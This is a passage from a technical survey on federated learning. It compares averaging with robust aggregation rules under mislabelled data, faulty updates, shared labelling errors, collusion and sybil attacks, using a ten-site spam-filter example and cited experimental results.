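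$$\frac{f}{n-f}\ \text{ for poisoned data}, \qquad\text{and at least like}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\ \text{ for invented updates.}$$

With 15 sites, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1 when five sites are bad, and 0.9 and 2.6 when seven are bad. The gap widens because the second expression grows rapidly as the number of bad sites approaches half the total.

The difference comes from what the bad sites can do when the one example changes. A data-poisoning site fixes its dataset before training, so if the shared model is almost the same in both runs, its gradients are too. The aggregator may still select different sites in the two runs, which accounts for the term $f/(n-f)$. A site that invents its updates can watch the messages and change its behaviour as soon as it detects the altered example. In the proof, this switch sends the two runs in opposite directions.

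The second bound holds only when at least a third of the sites are bad. For one bad site out of ten, no one has proved that invented updates are worse than bad data by more than a constant factor. But in a small simulation with 15 sites, Boudou and colleagues found that invented updates caused a larger generalisation error even when few sites were bad. These results have little bearing on plain averaging, which has no such guarantee because one invented update can move the average anywhere.

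Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, with which a site could show that it computed its update from a dataset it had committed to in advance, and that the data lay within an allowed range, without revealing any of the data. An attacker could then no longer invent updates and would have to poison the data instead, but the proof would not detect wrong labels.

### Faulty updates from honest administrators

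An honest administrator with perfectly labelled mail can also send a badly damaging update. Blanchard and colleagues include crashes, computation errors and stalled processes among the failures that a server should tolerate. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a system failure and a deliberate untargeted attack are the same problem for a server that looks only at the updates.

Some faults do little harm. If one of ten sites crashes and the server counts its missing gradient as zero, the model moves nine tenths as far in that round as it otherwise would. If a programming error reverses the sign of one site's gradient and all sites have similar data, the model moves eight tenths as far. Neither fault makes the site's update larger than normal, so averaging it with the other sites' updates still dilutes its effect.

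Other faults make the update too large. For example, the server may expect each site to send the change in its model, but after a software upgrade one site sends the whole model. In the estimation example, suppose all ten sites have the correct value of 50 and move halfway towards it in each round. When the shared estimate is 50, nine sites send a change of 0 and the faulty one sends 50, which raises the estimate to 55. Over later rounds the estimate settles at 62.5, although every site's data are right.

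Wrong units can have a similar effect even when the software works correctly. Suppose the spam filter uses message size as a feature, and nine administrators record it in kilobytes while the tenth records it in bytes. The tenth site's values are 1,000 times as large, so each of its messages can push the corresponding parameter up to 1,000 times as hard. After averaging across the ten sites, that push can still be 100 times as strong as the largest push from a correct site before averaging. The limit calculated for wrong labels holds only for features of a fixed length, so the training software has to enforce that length.

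Overflow is worse because dilution does not reduce it. If an administrator sets the step size too high, the parameters can grow at every step until they exceed the largest number the computer can store. The software then records them as infinite or as "not a number", and any average that includes "not a number" is itself "not a number". One such site among a million would make the shared model useless, and every site would receive that model in the next round.

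A simple cap on update size can miss an update that contains "not a number" (NaN) values. The server shrinks an update if its length is greater than $\tau$, but the length of such an update is also NaN. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is never greater than anything, so the update passes unchanged. The server needs a separate check that rejects any update containing NaN.

For finite faults, the cap works without anyone deciding whether the sender was careless or malicious. In a federation of ten organisations, it can also help find the cause. An attacker can keep each update just below the threshold, but a broken site will probably exceed it round after round, so the server's operator can ask the site's administrator to check the software.

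## Averaging everyone or discarding outliers

A cap on update size still leaves every site in the average. Most other defences replace the mean with a robust aggregator, which discards or shrinks outlying updates. Researchers designed the main aggregators to handle fabricated updates. Wrong labels have a limited effect, and against them these aggregators can do more harm than plain averaging because they also discard updates from honest sites with unusual data.

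### How the rules work

Suppose again that ten sites estimate a quantity. Nine report 50 and one mistakenly reports 60, so the mean is 51. The main rules treat these reports as follows, where $f$ is the number of bad sites that the server wants to tolerate, here one:

- The median sorts the reports and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. The result is 50. With many parameters, the server does this separately for each one.
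- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest values of each parameter and averages the rest. It drops the 60 and one of the 50s, and the result is 50.
- Krum, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single update. It adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, here seven, and picks the update with the smallest total. A report of 50 has a total of 0 and the report of 60 has a total of 700, so Krum picks 50.
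- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single number it is the same as the median, 50.
- Centred clipping starts from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can be from it before averaging. With a reference of 50 and a limit of 2, the 60 counts as 52, and the result is 50.2.
- FABA removes the update farthest from the mean, recalculates the mean and repeats this until it has removed $f$ updates. It removes the 60, and the result is 50.

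Most of these rules require the server to see each site's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, approximate the geometric median without showing the server individual updates. The server sends out a first estimate, and each site divides its usual weight by its distance from that estimate. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the reweighted mean, which becomes the next estimate. In the example, the estimate moves from 51 to 50.12 and then to 50.01. Three passes were enough in practice, but they triple the communication.

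The geometric median tolerates bad sites as long as they hold less than half of the total weight. If one site holds more than half, the geometric median is that site's update. Pillutla and colleagues also assume that bad sites calculate their new weights honestly, even if their updates are false.

In one set of simulations, some devices trained on photographic negatives of handwritten characters or on reversed text. The geometric median was more accurate than FedAvg with a simple linear model, but the two were about equal with neural networks. When bad devices instead sent updates designed to reverse the mean, FedAvg usually diverged, while the geometric median still converged.

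### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose the report of 60 is correct, because the tenth organisation really is different. The right shared estimate is then 51, the mean of all ten reports. The trimmed mean is still 50, so trimming now causes an error as large as the one it removed before.

Trimming can stop a spam filter from learning a word that appears at only one site. Suppose only one of ten organisations receives Finnish mail, and the word "lasku" (invoice) never appears in the other nine archives. Their gradients for that word's parameter are then zero. If the Finnish site's gradient is 0.4, the mean is 0.04, and the filter learns the word slowly. The trimmed mean drops the 0.4 and one of the zeros, so it is zero in every round and the filter never learns the word, even if all the Finnish labels are right.

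*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that existing robust rules can fail when data differ between sites, even if no site is bad. It proposes putting the sites into small random groups, averaging each group and applying the robust rule to the group averages. Suppose six sites honestly report 0 and four honestly report 1. The mean is 0.4, but the median is 0, which ignores the minority. If the server pairs the sites at random and takes the median of the five pair averages, the result is 0.5 in about 95% of the possible pairings.

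Grouping can also double the share of bad values, because one bad site among ten can spoil one of five pair averages. It would not help with the Finnish word, because only one pair average would differ from zero and the trimmed mean would drop it.

### Why no rule is always right

If a server receives nine reports of 50 and one of 60, and exactly one site is wrong, it cannot tell which. The mean of the honest reports is 50 if the 60 is wrong and 51.1 if one of the 50s is wrong. Any rule that uses only the reported numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so the best compromise is 50.56, which is off by 0.56 either way. The median is exactly right in the first case and off by 1.1 in the second, while the mean of all ten reports is off by 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

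*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* turns this into a general limit. Peng and colleagues rate a rule by a number $\rho$, such that the rule's output is never farther from the average of the honest updates than $\rho$ times the distance from that average to the most unusual honest update. They prove that if a fraction $\delta$ of the sites is bad, no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. With one bad site in ten, the limit is 0.125. The median reaches it exactly in the second case above, where its error is 1.11 and the most unusual honest site is 8.89 from the honest average. If half or more of the sites are bad, no rule can give such a guarantee.

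### The mean under wrong labels

Peng and colleagues compare the mean with these rules using two distances. The first, $\xi$, is the greatest distance from an honest site's gradient to the average honest gradient, so it measures heterogeneity. The second, $A$, is the greatest distance from a mislabelled site's gradient to the same average.

Suppose eight honest sites report 50, an unusual honest site reports 60 and a mislabelled site reports 55. The honest average is 51.1, so $\xi$ is 8.9 and $A$ is 3.9. The trimmed mean drops the honest 60 and keeps the mislabelled 55, which gives 50.6, an error of 0.49. The plain mean is 51.5, an error of 0.39, which equals $\delta A$.

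In their theory, each site sends the server a running average of its gradients, and the server takes one step per round. They measure the remaining error by the squared length of the honest sites' average gradient, which is zero at the best model. After long training, the error is at most

$$\text{constant}\times\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \text{constant}\times\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule},$$

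with the same constant in both. They also prove that no algorithm that treats all sites alike can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2).$$

If $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the mean matches this limit, so no rule can have a much better guarantee. If $A$ is much larger than $\xi$, as when all sites have similar data, the mean's guarantee is worse than the limit by a factor of $A^2/\xi^2$, and a robust rule can do better.

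For softmax regression, the two distances are of the same order when each honest site holds examples of only one class and no two sites share a class. The table gives the errors for this case, in units of $\xi^2$. The formulas leave out constants that differ between rules, but the last two columns include them, for ten sites.

| Rule | Error, up to constants | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ | $\delta=0.1$, with constants | $\delta=0.3$, with constants |
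|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 35 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 | 0.08 | 36 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | | |

With one bad site in ten, the formulas for the mean, the trimmed mean and FABA give similar values. With three bad sites in ten, FABA's guarantee is 100 times worse than the mean's, because three in ten is close to the one third at which FABA breaks down. All these figures except the lower limit are upper bounds, so a rule may do much better than the figures in its row.

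The mean's bound holds for any fraction of bad sites, but it is of little use when $\delta$ or $A$ is large. Although the mean is close to the best possible, the resulting model may still be poor. In softmax regression, no site's gradient can be longer than some length $G$, and $A$ can be as large as $2G$. In that worst case, with the theorem's constant of 15, the bound on the length of the final gradient is $\sqrt{15}\times 2\delta G$, or about $7.7\,\delta G$. When more than about 13% of sites are bad, this bound is larger than $G$, which even an untrained model's gradient cannot exceed.

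### Ten sites, one of them mislabelling

Peng and colleagues tested the rules with ten sites, one of which labelled every digit $b$ as $9-b$. In a harsher version, that site gave each image the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. They divided the training images among the sites evenly, moderately unevenly, or with one class per site.

With softmax regression on evenly mixed MNIST digits, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules, which came close to the accuracy of training without wrong labels. This fits the theory, because $\xi$ is small when the digits are evenly mixed. With one class per site, the mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression and for neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No rule matched training without wrong labels there, which is partly unavoidable because the mislabelling site had the only images of its class.

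The gradient formula explains why trimming fails when each site holds one class. Only the site with the 3s pushes the model to give images a higher score for "3", while the other nine push that score down. That site's update to those parameters is therefore an outlier, and the trimmed mean drops it. The same happens for every other digit, so most of what the model learns about a digit comes from images of other digits.

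Peng and colleagues added a finer test to the 2025 journal version, training a small neural network on MNIST with different mixes of digits and different shares of flipped labels at the one bad site. LFighter, a rule designed for flipped labels, groups similar updates and discards the smaller, denser group. The table shows the percentage of test digits classified correctly.

| Mix of digits across sites | Labels flipped at one site | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
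|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 0% | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Nearly even | 60% | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Nearly even | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Uneven | 60% | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Uneven | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
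| Very uneven | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Very uneven | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

On very uneven data, trimming lost more than 14 points even when every label was correct, which is more than the mean lost when one site flipped all its labels. When only 20% of one site's labels were flipped, as might happen through an administrator's mistakes, the mean lost less than 0.2 points in all six mixes tested.

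Averaging did badly when one site flipped all its labels and the data were moderately uneven, scoring about 11 points below FABA and LFighter. However, FABA was less accurate when the bad site flipped 60% of its labels than when it flipped all of them. This is probably because a partly mislabelled site is not always the farthest from the mean, so FABA sometimes removes an honest site instead.

When two or three of the ten sites flipped their labels, all the rules did worse, but the mean was still generally the best when each site had only one class.

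### When nothing limits the harm

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They argue that defending against invented updates is not excessive, even if attackers can only poison their data.

They suppose that $f$ of $n$ sites are bad, with $f$ below half of $n$, and measure heterogeneity by $\zeta^2$, the average squared distance between the honest sites' gradients and their mean. The loss must be smooth and satisfy a condition, weaker than strong convexity, that the gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. The constant $\mu$ measures how large. Under data poisoning, they prove, no algorithm of the usual kind can guarantee an extra loss below the order of

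$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server, like the two readings of the ten reports. A trimmed mean of running averages of the gradients provably reaches the same order even if the bad sites invent their updates. This method, though built for the stronger attack, is therefore about as good as any method can be against the weaker one.

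Bad sites also slow training down. The number of rounds needed to average out the noise from random sampling grows in proportion to $1+f$, where $f$ is the number of bad sites, so one bad site roughly doubles it and three quadruple it.

The two results assume different limits on the harm. Farhadkhani and colleagues let a poisoned site hold any data, so $A$ can be infinite and the plain mean has no guarantee. Peng and colleagues allow only wrong labels, which keeps $A$ finite. If $A$ is infinite in their formulas, the mean's error is also unlimited, while the lower limit becomes $\delta^2\xi^2$. Both results therefore imply that a robust rule is the right choice against unlimited harm.

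The different powers of the bad fraction $\delta$ don't contradict each other either, because $\xi$ measures how far the most unusual honest site is from the honest average, while $\zeta$ measures the typical distance. For example, if eight honest sites report 50, one honest site reports 60, and a tenth site is bad, then $\delta^2\xi^2$ is 0.79 and $\delta\zeta^2$ is 0.99.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare sites whose data are all corrupt with sites where only some examples are. If every site has $b$ corruptible examples out of $m$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients of single examples within a site, the best achievable extra loss is of the order of

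$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n} + \frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m}\right).$$

For the same share of corrupt data, fully poisoned sites therefore do more harm than corrupt examples spread across sites if sites differ from one another more than examples within a site do. The authors expect this in practice, but it may not hold for ten organisations with similar mail. To reach the bound, each site also has to trim the gradients of its own examples before sending their average.

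This seems to conflict with the experiment of Sabella and colleagues, where altered 9s at one site did much less harm than the same number spread over 45 sites. But their honest sites had similar data, so $\zeta$ was small and the formula also predicts little harm from one bad site. They also did not choose the altered images to do the most damage.

The optimality result covers only attacks that try to increase the overall error, not those that aim to cause errors on particular inputs. It also concerns how well a model trained on fresh samples fits the honest sites' data distributions, so it does not conflict with Boudou and colleagues' earlier result for models trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset.

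### Sites without a server

In peer-to-peer training, a robust rule has to decide which of a site's few neighbours to trust. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the mean's error stays at the order of $\delta^2A^2$ whatever the pattern of links. The result requires that the weights each site gives to the models it averages add up to one, and that the weights all sites give to any one model also add up to one. Every site then has the same long-run influence, so a mislabelling hub has no more influence than an isolated site. The networks described earlier, where hubs had extra influence, did not meet both conditions.

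The error of a robust rule depends instead on the largest share of bad sites in any honest site's neighbourhood, counting the site itself. Suppose nine honest sites form a chain, and a tenth site with mislabelled data is linked to all of them. Only a tenth of all sites are bad, but a site at either end of the chain averages three models, its own, its neighbour's and the bad site's, so its bad share is a third. When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the error of the best robust rule grows with the square of that share, 0.11, compared with 0.01 for the mean. The guarantee for robust rules also requires the honest sites to be well connected, and none of the rules that Peng and colleagues analysed met that requirement on this network.

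If a site with mislabelled data is in the middle of a chain, discarding its model cuts the network in two. Averaging keeps the halves connected, because the site still passes what it learns from each half to the other.

The experiments used ten sites, one of which mislabelled its data, and included softmax regression on MNIST and a larger neural network on CIFAR-100. When no two sites shared a class, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule on both of these communication networks and among the best on a better-connected one. When all sites had the same mix of classes, every method did well, and some robust rules were more accurate than the mean on the network with the mislabelling hub. The proofs assume that each site uses all its data in every step, but the CIFAR-100 experiments used random samples.

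### Averaging predictions instead of parameters

Sites can also train separate models and combine only their predictions. Ten spam filters would each give a message a spam probability, and a server would average the ten probabilities. The administrators could exchange the finished filters and run all ten locally to avoid showing private mail to one another's servers.

Each site's probability must be between 0 and 1, which limits how far a bad site can shift the average, even if it reports a false value. With ten equally weighted sites, one can shift the average spam probability by at most ten percentage points. If the average of ten correctly reported probabilities would be above 60% or below 40%, one bad site cannot change the decision at a 50% threshold.

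Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, point out that a robust rule can come very close to the honest average and still give the wrong decision. Suppose three filters give spam probabilities of 100%, 0% and 51%. The average is 50.3%, so the message is marked as spam, but an estimate only half a point lower would let it through. For the trimmed mean, they prove that the decision is safe if the gap between the two most likely classes is large compared with the disagreement among the sites.

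With one bad site in ten, the trimmed mean's guarantee requires the gap between the average probabilities of spam and non-spam to be at least 2.6 times the standard deviation of the sites' probabilities. If that deviation is ten percentage points, the average spam probability has to be above 63% or below 37%. The simple limit for plain averaging is less demanding, at 60% and 40%. The trimmed mean has the better guarantee only when the filters agree closely, with a standard deviation below about eight points.

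The experiments had 17 sites with different mixes of classes, and four of the sites were bad. When the bad sites reversed and doubled their models' scores, plain averaging reached 78.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the trimmed mean 74.8% and the median 65.8%. When they chose predictions to make the error as large as possible, the trimmed mean reached 74.9% and the other two about 66%. Under the strongest attack, all three fell to between 39% and 45%.

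Dhasade and colleagues did better by training a small neural network to combine the predictions. They trained it on simulated attacks and added a trimmed mean when using it. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 49.6%. On news articles, its lowest accuracy under any attack was 77.5%, about 22 points above that of the best simple rule. The server needs correctly labelled data to train this network. They reserved a tenth of the training data for it, but the mail administrators could not do this without pooling some of their mail.

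### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on what can go wrong and how much the sites' data differ:

| What can go wrong | Similar data at all sites | Very different data |
|---|---|---|
| A minority of wrong labels at a few sites | Mean; robust rules do about as well | Mean |
| Nearly all labels wrong at one site | FABA or LFighter | Mean, unless the sites' data overlap enough for LFighter to work |
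| Broken or invented updates | Trimmed mean, or the geometric median with secure aggregation | Mean with a cap on update size, or a robust rule applied to random groups |

The proofs suggest a rough test for choosing between the mean and a robust rule when labels are wrong. The mean's guarantee depends on $\delta A$ and a robust rule's on $\rho\xi$. With one bad site in ten, no rule's $\rho$ can be below 0.125, so the mean has the better guarantee whenever $A$ is less than 1.25 times $\xi$. For FABA, whose proven $\rho$ is 0.29, that threshold rises to 2.9 times $\xi$. The server cannot measure $A$ or $\xi$ without knowing which sites are honest, but the administrators usually know whether their mail is similar.

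For ten mail administrators who trust one another but sometimes mislabel mail, the mean is the better default, particularly if one receives kinds of mail that the others do not. A generous cap on update size would protect them from a broken or fabricated update without discarding anyone's contribution. If they had similar mail and expected an attack, the trimmed mean would be safer.

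## Errors that many sites share

The mean and the robust rules that can replace it both rely on most sites being right about any given kind of message. Suppose all ten mail administrators import the same blocklist, a published list of senders whose mail counts as spam, and the list wrongly includes a payroll company. Every administrator marks the company's payslip notices as spam. Because every site sends the same error, no update looks unusual and averaging doesn't reduce the error. The variance formula gives the same result, since averaging ten sites whose errors have a correlation of one leaves the variance the same as for one site.

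Suppose payslip notices are 1% of the mail at each organisation. The blocklist mislabels all of them, so the filter blocks these notices at all ten organisations. If each administrator had instead mislabelled a random 1% of their mail, about 99% of the labels for every kind of message would still be right, and the filter would hardly change.

If four of the ten organisations import the list, 40% of the labels on payslip notices are wrong, but an ideal filter still delivers the notices. If six import it, the filter blocks the notices everywhere, including at the four organisations that labelled them correctly.

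### How sites come to make the same mistake

Administrators can make the same mistakes without contacting one another. They may follow the same labelling guide, buy the same filtering software or leave the same default setting unchanged. The same messages may also confuse them, since a genuine bank alert that resembles a scam can mislead people at every organisation.

The shared model can also spread errors if administrators use its outputs as training labels. The filter sorts mail into folders, and the easiest way to build next year's archive is to copy those folders. If the filter wrongly blocks payslip notices and people at each organisation move fewer than half of them back to the inbox, most of the new labels for those notices are wrong, and the next filter blocks them again.

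This loop also makes the error harder to correct. Before it starts, six of the ten administrators have used the faulty blocklist. If two of them corrected their own labels, six archives would be right, which could fix the filter. Once all ten have copied the filter's verdicts, the same two corrections leave eight archives wrong.

### Measuring dilution

In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared the mean with robust rules) directly measured how well averaging dilutes wrong labels. They simulated 20 sites with different mixes of images and changed 40% of the labels at each. Each site had its own pattern of errors, ranging from one wrong class for each true class to many.

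Each site split its data into two halves. The sites used FedAvg to train one shared model on all the first halves and another on all the second halves. They used each model to check only the labels in the halves it had not trained on, so it could not have memorised them. If it still predicted a wrong label, either it had learned the mistake from other examples or the image was hard to classify.

The table shows how often the models repeated wrong labels. The last two rows use labels from human annotators, about 40% of which are also wrong.

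| Labels | Wrong labels repeated by a model that trained on them | Wrong labels repeated by a model that did not |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial errors | 36.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, artificial errors | 59.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 64.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 68.1% | 12.4% |

When each site had its own confusions, almost none remained after averaging. Human errors remained far more often, which Peng and colleagues attribute to plausible confusions that recur across sites. The figures for human errors probably overstate this effect, because people tend to mislabel images that are hard to recognise, and a model may misclassify a blurred cat as a dog without having learned the mistake from the labels.

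Peng and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled test. They kept the images, the mislabelled examples and the number of wrong classes at each site the same, but made all sites choose their wrong classes from one common ranking. On CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels that the models repeated rose from 4.7% to 11.2%. On CIFAR-100 it barely changed, from 0.6% to 0.7%, because most sites spread their errors over so many classes that a common ranking made little difference. They did only one training run for each condition.

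Shared errors did only modest harm in this test. A model trained on all the labels with equal weight lost 2.05 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The right label was still the most common for each class. If all sites were the same size, the test's settings imply that the most common wrong label would make up about 24% of a class's labels, compared with 60% for the right one. With the blocklist, the wrong label makes up 100%.

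### Estimating trust in a label

Peng and colleagues built these models for Federated Second Opinion (FedSO), a method that estimates the probability that each label is right. It combines the prediction of the model that was not trained on that label with the site's information about its own mistakes.

Suppose site $k$ gave an example the label $j$. Let $q(c)$ be the probability that the unseen model gives to class $c$, and $m(c)$ the average of that probability over many examples. Let $\pi_k(c)$ be the share of class $c$ at the site, and $T_k(j\mid c)$ the site's noise transition matrix. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true class is $c$ is proportional to

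$$\frac{q(c)}{m(c)}\;\pi_k(c)\;T_k(j \mid c).$$

The trust in the label is this probability for $c=j$, after rescaling so that the probabilities of all classes add up to one.

Suppose a message is labelled "spam", but the unseen model gives it a 20% chance of being spam and an 80% chance of being a newsletter. Assume that both classes are equally common and that each site labels 90% of its spam correctly. If the message comes from a site that marks 40% of its newsletters as spam, the trust in the label is $0.18/(0.18+0.32)$, or 36%. If the site marks only 1% of its newsletters as spam, the trust is 96%.

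No site knows its own transition matrix, so each must estimate it. A site starts with a standard guess, uses it to calculate the probable true class of each example, and recounts how often it confuses each pair of classes. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle. The sites then train a final model on all the original labels, weighting each label by the trust placed in it. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of total weight on wrong labels from 40% to 7.1%.

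FedSO needs both a model that has not trained on the site's labels and the site's record of confusions. On CIFAR-100, it rejected 11.7% of the correct labels and accepted 8.4% of the wrong ones. Using that model's probabilities alone would have rejected 70.9% of the correct labels, because many images are hard to recognise. Using the record of confusions with a model that had trained on the labels would have accepted 96.7% of the wrong ones.

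Plain FedAvg classified 72.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and FedSO 87.8%. Besides using trust weights, FedSO starts from a network that the sites have trained without labels, and it uses symmetric cross-entropy, the robust loss that did well in earlier comparisons. These two changes alone raised accuracy to 82.1%, and the trust weights added the remaining 5.7 points. On the human labels, FedSO reached 83.5% on CIFAR-10, against 69.1% for FedAvg, and 61.4% on CIFAR-100, against 50.9%.

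### What a second opinion cannot see

FedSO would not catch the faulty blocklist. Both of its models would train on payslip notices labelled "spam", so each would confidently predict "spam" for the notices it had not seen. Every site would find that its labels match these predictions and give the wrong labels a trust close to 100%.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a labelling convention from an error. If all ten administrators mark newsletters as spam, they may be making a mistake or following a policy their users want, and the labels are identical in both cases.

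The method also assumes that each site labels every class correctly more than half the time. In the human labels for CIFAR-100, 25 of the 100 classes break this assumption. On CIFAR-100, the method assigned more trust to a randomly chosen correct label than to a randomly chosen wrong one 96.5% of the time with artificial errors, but 88.9% of the time with human ones.

### Bias that spreads from a few sites

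A pattern in a few sites' data can also reach every participant, since they all receive the same model. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied this with American census data, treating the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 sites with 1,000 training examples each. For each model, they compared people with the same true outcome and measured the largest gap between groups in how often the model made a positive prediction, such as a high income.

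| Prediction and groups | Each site alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

Joining the federation made income predictions more accurate at almost every site, but it widened the average gap between the sexes. Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training can add bias of its own. Their evidence is mixed. For health coverage and employment, the federated model had a smaller gap than the sites' own models and about the same gap as the pooled model. For income by sex, the pooled model's gap varied by about 0.03 between runs, more than it differed from the federated model's gap.

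The evidence that bias spreads between sites is stronger. In the income task, sites whose own models had the largest fairness gaps got a fairer model by joining, while sites with small gaps got a less fair one. In each round, training at the least biased site narrowed the gap, and the next averaging step widened it again. Dilution affects labelling errors in the same way, helping the careless administrator at the expense of the careful ones.

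Chang and Shokri traced the gap between the sexes to the 104 parameters, out of 1,792, that the model applied directly to a person's sex. Biased sites increased these parameters during local training, and averaging passed the increase on. Multiplying the parameters by 0.1 after training cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and reduced accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.9%. This repair requires knowing which parameters to change, and they would have been harder to find if the model had inferred sex from other information.

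These labels were census records and not an administrator's mistakes, so the experiment does not measure how labelling errors spread.

### Sites that collude

When sites share a labelling mistake, they can do more damage with far fewer wrong labels. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 50 sites and had some of them relabel every dog as a cat. The table shows the resulting drop in the share of dogs that the shared model recognised.

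| Colluding sites | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in dogs recognised (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

When about 40% of the dog images were mislabelled, the model no longer recognised any dogs. Dogs are a tenth of the images, so only about 4% of all training labels were wrong, and overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could have mistaken this for an ordinary bad run.

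An ideal classifier would still have recognised dogs, because 60% of them had the right label. The network may have failed partly because the server picked only five sites per round. With 20 colluders among the 50 sites, colluders would have been the majority of those picked in about 31% of rounds.

Collusion had the most effect in the last rounds of training. When 10% of sites colluded, the final model correctly identified 57.5% of dogs if at least one colluder took part in the last round, and 73.1% if none did. When colluders stopped after round 75 of 200, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as if they had never taken part.

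Tolpegin and colleagues also showed that the server could detect the colluders. It took the part of each update that feeds the output for dogs and compressed it to two numbers. On a chart of these numbers, the colluders formed a separate cluster, even when they were only 2% of sites. All sites had similar data in this test, so honest updates resembled one another. With more varied data, an honest organisation with unusual mail might also stand out.

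### One participant with many identities

An attacker who cannot recruit other sites can sometimes create fake ones, known as sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) tested this in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* with ten honest sites, each of which held images of a single digit. They then added fake sites that labelled 1s as 7s. With one fake site, the model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, that figure rose to 96.2%, while the model's accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

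Ten honest sites outnumbered the two fake ones, but only one honest site had any 1s. The fake sites therefore had a two-to-one majority on that digit, and adding more honest sites without 1s would not have changed it. Fung and colleagues point out that weighting sites by dataset size does not solve the problem, because an attacker can copy the same data many times.

Ten mail administrators can prevent this by checking that each participant is a real organisation. Prevention is harder in a federation of phones, because one person can open many accounts.

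Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence in which the server adds up each site's updates over time, compares their directions, and reduces the influence of sites whose updates point the same way. It assumes that colluders' updates resemble one another much more than honest ones do, an assumption that *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also describes. FoolsGold also needs at least one honest site with data for every class.

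Robust aggregators usually penalise updates that differ from the rest, whereas FoolsGold penalises updates that are too similar. It can therefore penalise honest organisations whose mail is similar. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, FoolsGold reduced the success rate of the attackers' chosen errors on MNIST from 76.7% to 47.9% under poisoned data, but it also cut average accuracy from 89.6% to 49.9%.

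### When half of the sites agree on an error

Suppose five sites report 50, five report 60, and one group is wrong. As with the single report of 60 earlier, the server cannot tell which. Any rule that treats sites alike must give the same answer whichever group is wrong, and an answer close to 50 is far from 60. Choosing a group by coin toss would pick the wrong one half the time.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) showed in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that if half or more of the sites may be faulty, no deterministic method can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of the best model for the honest sites, because the faulty sites can place their false answer arbitrarily far away.

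Even when fewer than half of the sites are faulty, the honest sites' data must overlap enough. Let $n$ be the total number of sites and $f$ the number of faulty sites that the server must tolerate. Liu and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ only if leaving up to $f$ more sites out of any group of $n-f$ never moves the group's best model by more than $\epsilon$. When this condition holds, their method achieves an error of $2\epsilon$, but it is too slow for practical use.

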